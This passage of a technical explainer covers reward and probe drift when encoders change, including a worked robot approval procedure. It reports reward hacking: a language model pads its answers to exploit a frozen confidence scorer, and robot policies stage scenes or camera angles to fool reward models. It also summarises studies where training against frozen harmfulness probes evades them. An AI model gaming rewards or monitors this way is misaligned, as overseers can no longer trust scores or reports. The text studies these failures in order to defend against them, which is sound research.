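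Training can also select for drift when no gradient flows through the objective into the features, if the network being trained supplies those features. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually enters training as a plain number. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more common, but it also changes the features of every output, and the next scores depend on the new features. This selection is weaker because each update compares outputs, not encoders. A team that picks the checkpoint with the highest score does compare encoders, so it can select for drift without any gradient.

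Training a reward head to predict saved rewards also sends gradients into the encoder, but it doesn't favour inflated scores, because a prediction that is too high is as much an error as one that is too low. Like DreamerV3, *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) never applies gradients from the policy or the value network to its world model.

Four changes to the training setup can limit selected drift:

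| Remedy | Path it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the objective's gradient at the features | Direct changes to the encoder that raise the score | Drift from the encoder's other losses, and inputs that mislead the score |
| Give the policy and the objective separate encoders | Changes to the objective's features through policy training | Drift if the objective's encoder keeps training, and misleading inputs |
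| Score with a frozen copy | Any change in the features that the objective reads | Misleading inputs |
| Refit the readout on fresh labels | Lasting gains from movements that the labels reveal | Wrong labels, unlabelled kinds of output, and lost information |

### Stopping the gradient

With *gradient stopping*, the optimizer treats the features as constants when it trains on the objective. In the example, it could then change s but not a.

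In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in agents whose *actor*, which chooses actions, and *critic*, which estimates their long-run reward, share an image encoder. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic values highly, but if this training also adjusts the encoder, it changes the critic's values. Blocking the actor's gradient from the encoder, while the critic still trained it on real rewards, improved results considerably on simulated control tasks. The experiment establishes that letting the actor's gradient reach the encoder hurt learning, but not that it inflated the critic's values.

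According to *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), most later papers adopted this rule. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) traced a similar instability in agents with a shared memory network to extra gradient terms in the actor's loss. *MATE* (2026) removes those terms by treating the shared features m and the critic's weights as constants during the actor's update. The actor can then raise the value Q(m, a) only by changing the action a.

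The encoder can still drift for other reasons. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the policy's gradient never reaches the encoder, which trains on its own loss. But the policy collects the images for that training, so it still influences the features. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) stops gradients at both ends of its training targets so that the targets don't drift with the encoder, but other losses still train the encoder.

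Blocking too many gradients can keep an encoder from learning which features matter for the task. *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space* (2021) trains an encoder to keep information it can predict over time. With random backgrounds, the reward model could be trained separately from the encoder. With natural video backgrounds, which are also predictable, the encoder needed the gradient from the reward-prediction error to focus on what mattered for the task. A team should therefore block the gradient from reward maximization and, where possible, keep the gradient from reward prediction.

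### Separate encoders

Giving the objective a separate encoder blocks the same path and lets the two encoders learn different things. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that when the actor and critic had separate encoders, the actor's learned information relevant to actions, while the critic's learned about values and how the environment changes.

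*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) found that separate transformers for the actor and critic trained stably but required more compute. A shared transformer performed worse unless it was frozen for part of training. These critics kept learning from real rewards, so neither study tested whether a stored objective keeps its meaning.

### Scoring with a frozen copy

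*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used a frozen scorer to train a 12-billion-parameter language model to correct its own false claims. A larger model with web search labelled example corrections, and the researchers trained small probes to predict those labels. During reinforcement learning, the probes scored each new correction using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

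After 360 training steps, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims unaided, as the system also used a separate set of probes to find doubtful claims and picked the best of 32 corrections. When Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations instead, the probes picked corrections that succeeded about as often. So the features had hardly drifted in ways that affected the choice of correction, at least in the single run they checked. They caution that further optimization might change this.

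A frozen scorer can be cheap to set up. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a reward probe on a frozen judge model using 500 responses that cost about $2.43 to label.

A policy can still find inputs that a frozen scorer scores wrongly. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a language model earned reward when a scoring model was confident in its answer. When the scorer was frozen, the language model began appending an extra, already solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates, which raised the reward without helping to solve the question.

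When the researchers used the current model as its own scorer, they saw no such behaviour. But this isn't a reason to prefer a moving scorer in general, because *Know When to Explore* (2025) also rewarded the trained model's own certainty and found the signal prone to exploitation. The paper rescaled the certainty values within each group of responses so that extreme values would not earn extra reward. A similar rescaling would remove the benefit of shrinking *a* in the example, but a more flexible encoder could still move the features of position 3 closer to those of the goal.

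### Fixed and refitted probes on language models

The most direct comparison comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), which fine-tuned language models with probe scores as the only signal for the target behaviour. The gradient passed through the probe into the model, so training could directly change the features the probe read.

For the harmfulness tests, the researchers used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse requests. They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts. At each of 50 training steps, the model wrote new responses, and the probe gave every word's activation h a score z(h), with positive scores meaning "harmful". Training reduced

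max(0, 1 + z(h))

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second penalty limited changes in how the model answered ordinary requests.

The researchers compared freezing the probe, updating it after every model step, and discarding it after every step and fitting a new one. For both the updated and the new probes, they passed the same 1,500 labelled texts through the current model. They also tried sets of 16 probes on nonlinear features, where a set flags an activation if any of its probes does.

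Another language model rated the responses to 40 new harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1:

| Model and probe | Before | Frozen | Updated | Fitted anew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

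With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero but most of the harmful behaviour remained. The activations of harmful and harmless texts had moved together across the probe's fixed boundary, so the probe classified both as harmless. Newly fitted linear probes could still separate the two groups, with an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

Repeatedly refitted probes turned by up to about 90° from their starting direction and still provided a useful signal. To see why refitting helps, suppose harmful texts score 2, harmless texts score −2 and the boundary is at 0. The loss on a harmful text is 3. If every score shifts down by 4, harmful texts score −2 and their loss falls to zero, although the texts haven't changed. Refitting moves the boundary to the new midpoint, and the loss returns to 3. With refitting, shifting all the activations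 brings no lasting gain, so training is more likely to change the responses themselves.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B for 30 steps against probes for dishonesty. With updated probes, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to 63% with a linear probe and to 70% with 16 nonlinear ones. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 questions they used to measure the gains. For harmfulness, they chose checkpoints on one set of requests and tested them on another.

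#### An earlier study with milder effects

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found much less damage when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model against frozen probes. The probes' AUC ended at 0.94–0.96 when the gradient passed through them, compared with 0.97 after the same fine-tuning without the probes. Newly fitted probes reached 0.96–0.97.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A uniform shift in scores, like the one that made the frozen probes fail in the later study, doesn't change AUC. The probe penalty also improved behaviour only slightly. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced it only to 35%.

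Wehner and Fritz also used a probe to label the better and worse response in each pair, then trained the model to prefer the better ones. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and the training probe kept an AUC of 0.98. They suggest that learning these preferences led the model to keep the features the probe used. A simpler explanation is that they scored all the responses with the original model before training, so later changes in the features couldn't alter the labels. Their results come from one noisy run per method.

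### What refitting depends on

Refitting works only if the labels are correct and don't come from the drifting features. Each label in the September study stayed valid as the features changed, as a saved reward does.

But the researchers refitted the probes on old texts and applied them to new responses. If training changes the activations for the model's own responses but not for the labelled texts, refitting won't correct the boundary. The later tests of fresh probes don't rule out this problem, because they used labelled texts from the original datasets and, in at least one case, responses from the base model. A team can reduce the risk by labelling samples of current outputs, especially the highest-scoring ones.

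The team also needs an evaluation that doesn't use the probe. The researchers examined the responses and found that the harmfulness score had often fallen because the models changed the subject or produced repetitive, broken text. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the chosen checkpoints with updated probes. The probe had no information about what a good answer looks like. In the honesty tests, however, the answers stayed coherent.

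A rising acceptance rate can't replace this evaluation. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a verifier accepts a share p of answers, and a share q of those are wrong, so the share both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward goes up, but accepted correct answers fall from 45% to 40% of all answers.

### Stronger optimization

The September study does not show whether its results would hold under stronger optimization. Its runs lasted only 30 or 50 steps, and the researchers refit a single linear probe with 2,000 updates after each step. Longer runs, larger model updates or less frequent refits would allow more selected drift.

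Studies of other learned scorers suggest that errors grow with training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to satisfy lists of criteria, as judged by another language model. With a weak judge on medical questions, about 39% of newly credited criteria were credited wrongly early in training, rising by roughly 25 percentage points by the end. The model's performance peaked at step 200 and then declined, while a model trained with a stronger judge kept improving.

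Refitting the reward model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeatedly refitted a reward model during training, using a trusted model as a stand-in for human judgment. The gap between the learned reward and the trusted one shrank, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

Frozen probes will therefore probably still fail under stronger optimization, since 50 steps were already enough to make them fail. Refitted probes are less certain to keep working. Fresh linear probes lost 0.02–0.04 in AUC on models trained against the sets of 16 nonlinear probes, and when the researchers fitted new probes from scratch after every step, harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers. These losses are small, but if they continued over thousands of steps, too little information would eventually remain for refitting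 to work.

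## Choosing a remedy and approving an encoder update

The right remedy depends on how good the current encoder is, whether labels keep arriving, whether the team has kept its raw inputs, who trains the encoder, and whether the objective's gradient can reach it. With any remedy, the team has to test the repaired objective before the robot relies on it.

### The order of the questions

The team should first check that the new encoder is worth adopting. Zhao and colleagues begin their planner for search upgrades with this check. In two of their model pairs, the new model was no real improvement. Results measured on a million passages also didn't always hold for the full collection of 8.8 million. A robot team should likewise compare encoders on images from the place where the robot will work.

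**Is the current encoder good enough to freeze?** If a new head works on held-out anchor images that include the lighting and objects the team expects, the team can freeze the encoder and stop here. If only the policy needs better features, the team can just keep a frozen copy of the encoder for the objective.

If a sensor or a person keeps supplying correct rewards, the team can train the head together with the encoder.

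A team needs its raw inputs to re-encode goals or refit heads. If a supplier is about to withdraw the old encoder, the team should first store that encoder's features for the anchor set so that it can still fit an adapter later.

If the team controls the encoder's training, it can add a score penalty or a compatibility loss before the features change. Otherwise, it can only make repairs afterward.

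If a remedy leaves the objective's encoder trainable, the team should either block the gradient from reward maximization from reaching the encoder or score with a frozen copy. Otherwise, training can undo the repair.

| Remedy | What it holds fixed | What it needs | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | All features | An encoder that already has the right information | No adaptation to new conditions | A detail that the reward needs is missing |
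| Frozen copy for the objective | The objective's score for each input | Room to run a second encoder | An extra pass per input | The policy finds inputs that the copy scores wrongly |
| Joint training | Agreement with the labels | A steady supply of correct labels | Continued labelling | Labels stop or miss rare states |
| Target network | Nothing permanently | Real rewards in the training targets | A second copy of the network | The copy follows the drift |
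| Regularizer | Weights, outputs, features or scores, depending on the penalty | A fixed reference | Slower learning of new tasks | The reference moves with each update |
| Backward-compatible training | Comparability with old embeddings | Control of the new encoder's training | Often some accuracy | The average improves while one goal fails |
| Re-encoding goals | The choice of goal image | The raw goal images | One pass per goal | Near misses change order |
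| Refitting the head | Agreement with the labels | Labelled raw inputs | A new fit after each update | The head uses a different cue |
| Adapter | An approximation of the old features | Inputs passed through both encoders | A new map for each encoder | Large errors on rare states |

### An approval from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A robot has moved to a darker kitchen, and its team has updated the encoder by training it on images from there. The robot's computer is too slow to run both the old and new encoders. The team is getting no new labels, but it has kept its labelled images and can still run the old encoder on a server.

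The team sets aside 200 labelled pairs of states and uses none of them to fit a head or a map. In each pair, a person has marked the state that should earn the higher reward. Random guessing would order about half of the pairs correctly.

| Scoring method | Correct | Fixed | Broken | Change from the old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 188 (94%) | | | |
| Old head on new features | 122 (61%) | 6 | 72 | −33 ± 7.3 points |
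| Old head after an affine map | 182 (91%) | 3 | 9 | −3 ± 3.4 points |
| Refitted head | 190 (95%) | 7 | 5 | +1 ± 3.4 points |

A "fixed" pair is one that the old system ordered wrongly and the new method orders correctly, and a "broken" pair is the reverse. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

In the three-readout test, the unchanged head does little better than guessing, while the mapped and refitted heads both work. This means the information has moved but is still available.

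#### What 200 pairs can detect

The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the old system it is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 97%.

Both systems score the same pairs, so the team can compare them pair by pair, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language models. If F pairs are fixed and R are broken, the standard error of the change is

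√(F + R − (F − R)²/n) / n

*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) uses the same variance to compare search systems. The formula gives 1.7 points for the mapped head, so chance could explain its 3-point drop and the refitted head's 1-point gain, but not the unchanged head's 33-point loss.

Miller also gives a formula for the smallest change that a test can reliably detect. If about 6% of pairs change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a test with 200 pairs has about an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 4.9 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-point change takes about 1,180 pairs, and a 1-point change about 4,700.

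These figures assume that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs come from 40 videos, five from each, and the five pairs from a video are either all correct or all incorrect, the test has only 40 independent observations, and the standard error at 94% rises to 3.8 points. In one of Miller's examples, accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

Weighting states by how often the robot meets them can also reduce the effective sample size. When Zhao and colleagues simulated a stream dominated by popular searches, 3,490 judged queries were equivalent to only 93 equally weighted ones.

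#### Looking at the broken pairs

The team should examine the broken pairs individually, because a better average can hide serious losses. Irankhah and Arif replaced a keyword search system with newer ones. On a set of financial questions, one newer system found relevant passages for 184 questions that the old system had failed on, but failed on 28 that the old system had handled.

The measured loss also depends on how success is defined. For questions that need several passages, the same replacement lost 2.2% of the old system's successes when finding any relevant passage counted as success, and 13.7% when the search had to find all of them. If the robot's cup must be upright and on its mark, the team should count only states that meet both conditions.

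Some pairs may break for reasons unrelated to the encoder. Irankhah and Arif estimated how often this happens by slightly changing the old system's settings. On the multi-passage questions, each small change broke 9 of 6,484 successes, compared with 125–156 for the replacements. The robot team can estimate its own rate by refitting a head on the old features and counting the pairs that break.

#### Choosing a repair

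A frozen copy would preserve the old scores exactly, but the robot can't run it. The team chooses the refitted head because seven of the mapped head's nine broken pairs involve cups that lean slightly, and those states matter most near the goal. The 4-point difference between the two heads would be a weak reason by itself. The team keeps the mapped head to check the refitted head, which may have learned a different cue.

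Correct ordering doesn't guarantee a correct reward scale or cut-off, so the team also compares the sizes of the new and old rewards and measures how often fallen cups pass the cut-off.

#### Testing on new states

The team used the 200 pairs to choose the repair, so the refitted head's result on them may be partly luck. The team therefore labels 1,200 new pairs from conditions in which the old system worked well, and decides in advance to reject the update if the confidence interval includes a loss of 2 points or more. The old system orders 1,126 pairs correctly and the refitted head orders 1,132 correctly, correcting 40 of the old system's errors and introducing 34 new ones. The change in accuracy is +0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.9, so the refitted head passes.

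The team tests images from the dark kitchen separately. The old system does badly on them, so including them in the comparison could hide losses elsewhere.

Next, the team retrains the policy on the new reward under supervision, because the policy may reach states that no test set contains. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy on a separate benchmark was a much poorer guide to how well they trained a language model than their accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set.

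The team runs the old and new policies 150 times each, and a person checks every cup. The old policy leaves 120 cups upright and the new one 129. However, the new reward head counts 12 leaning cups as successes, up from 3 under the old system. That is an increase of 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5.

*CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robot policies trained on learned visual rewards. Failures involving the wrong object became more common even as task success rose, and the reward model still separated successes from failures overall. *Robometer* (2026) reports that another reward model, RoboReward, often gave the maximum score when a robot handled something other than the target bowl. Checking only reward accuracy and task success can miss such errors, so a team should also count each kind of failure. In this case, the team withholds approval.

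### When one old feature becomes two

The leaning cups passed because the new encoder separates two properties that the old one combined. One new feature, u, is 1 if the cup is upright, and the other, v, is 1 if the cup looks upright from this camera. A cup that leans directly toward the camera can look upright. None of the old labelled images showed such a cup, so u and v were equal in all of them.

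| Case | u | v | Old label | Head r = u | Head r = v | Head r = (u + v)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, in plain view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lying on its side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning toward the camera | 0 | 1 | None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Upright, mostly hidden by a box | 1 | 0 | None | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three heads fit every old label, as does r = au + (1 − a)v for any number a. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

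The fitting method then determines the head by default, and the result depends on the arbitrary scale of the features. A small penalty on large weights gives u and v equal influence if they are on the same scale. If the encoder outputs v at three times the scale of u, the same penalty gives a leaning cup a reward of about 0.9.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how models with equally good held-out results can behave very differently in use, and gives examples from computer vision, medicine and language.

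It was similarly unclear whether the probes Tsatsos studied detected harmful requests or requests that only sound harmful. On the XSTest prompts, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15–0.20 in AUC, but on prompts from other sources their lead was sometimes as small as 0.03. Tsatsos concluded that the probes partly detected the appearance of harm.

In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robot policies trained with rewards from general-purpose models learned to arrange objects or the camera so that the reward model reported success when the task was not done.

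De Blanc's 2011 method for goals stated in an old model of the world can't resolve this ambiguity. If the old model treats upright and leaning cups as the same state, both get the same value, whichever one the designers wanted. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a variable can be translated between two models, but variables that meet them don't always exist.

#### What further labels can settle

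The team needs labels for cases on which the possible heads disagree. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) found such cases by training several heads to fit the same labels while making their predictions on new, unlabelled images as independent of one another as possible. They then labelled the images on which the heads disagreed most and kept the head that did best on them. In tests where a misleading cue matched every training label, this method did better with four new labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

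This method works only if one of the heads uses the right feature and the unlabelled images include the ambiguous cases. The robot team can find more such cases among the states its retrained policy reaches.

Labelers also need information that the robot's camera doesn't capture. Someone looking only at the camera's image might label a leaning cup as upright, so the team needs a side camera or a person at the table.

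Other cases require a decision about the goal. If a box hides an upright cup, a side camera can show that the cup is upright, but not whether the arm should be rewarded for a result its own camera can't verify. It may also be unclear whether the arm should be rewarded when the cup is standing upside down. The person responsible for the robot has to decide what counts as success, and the team can then label examples accordingly.

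Running the old encoder on these cases shows how the old objective scored them. If it gave leaning cups a high reward, the team has to decide whether to preserve that behaviour or change the objective.

### Approving the update and planning a rollback

The team labels 60 leaning or partly hidden cups with the help of a side camera, refits the head and trains the policy again. The team works in rounds because refitting after every policy update would usually be impractical. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) took the same approach with language models and found that training the policy until it stopped improving before each refit worked well.

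In the next 150 runs, the arm leaves 131 cups upright, and the head wrongly accepts 3 leaning ones. The team repeats its earlier tests on fresh pairs, and the head passes again. The team approves the update but continues to check the robot's work, because the true rate of false successes could still be almost 6%.

The old system has to stay available during this period. Search engineers usually build and test a second index before they switch traffic to it and retire the old one. The robot team similarly saves the old encoder, image preprocessing, head, goals, cut-offs, world model and policy as one version, because restoring only the encoder would pair it with a head and policy made for different features.

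Before the switch, the team agrees to return to the old version in any of these cases:

- A saved anchor image gets a different score on the robot than it did in testing, beyond rounding error.
- A person finds 6 or more false successes in a weekly sample of 100 runs that the head scored as successful.
- The refitted and mapped heads disagree on new images twice as often as they did in testing.

If the true rate of false successes in the weekly sample is 2%, the second rule triggers by chance in about 1.5% of weeks. If the rate rises to 8%, it triggers in about 82% of weeks. At the 2% rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is about 56%, which is acceptable if the old version is still safe to use and can be restored quickly.

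After a rollback, the team also has to recompute or discard any saved rewards that came from the rejected head. Otherwise, the restored agent will learn from the same errors.
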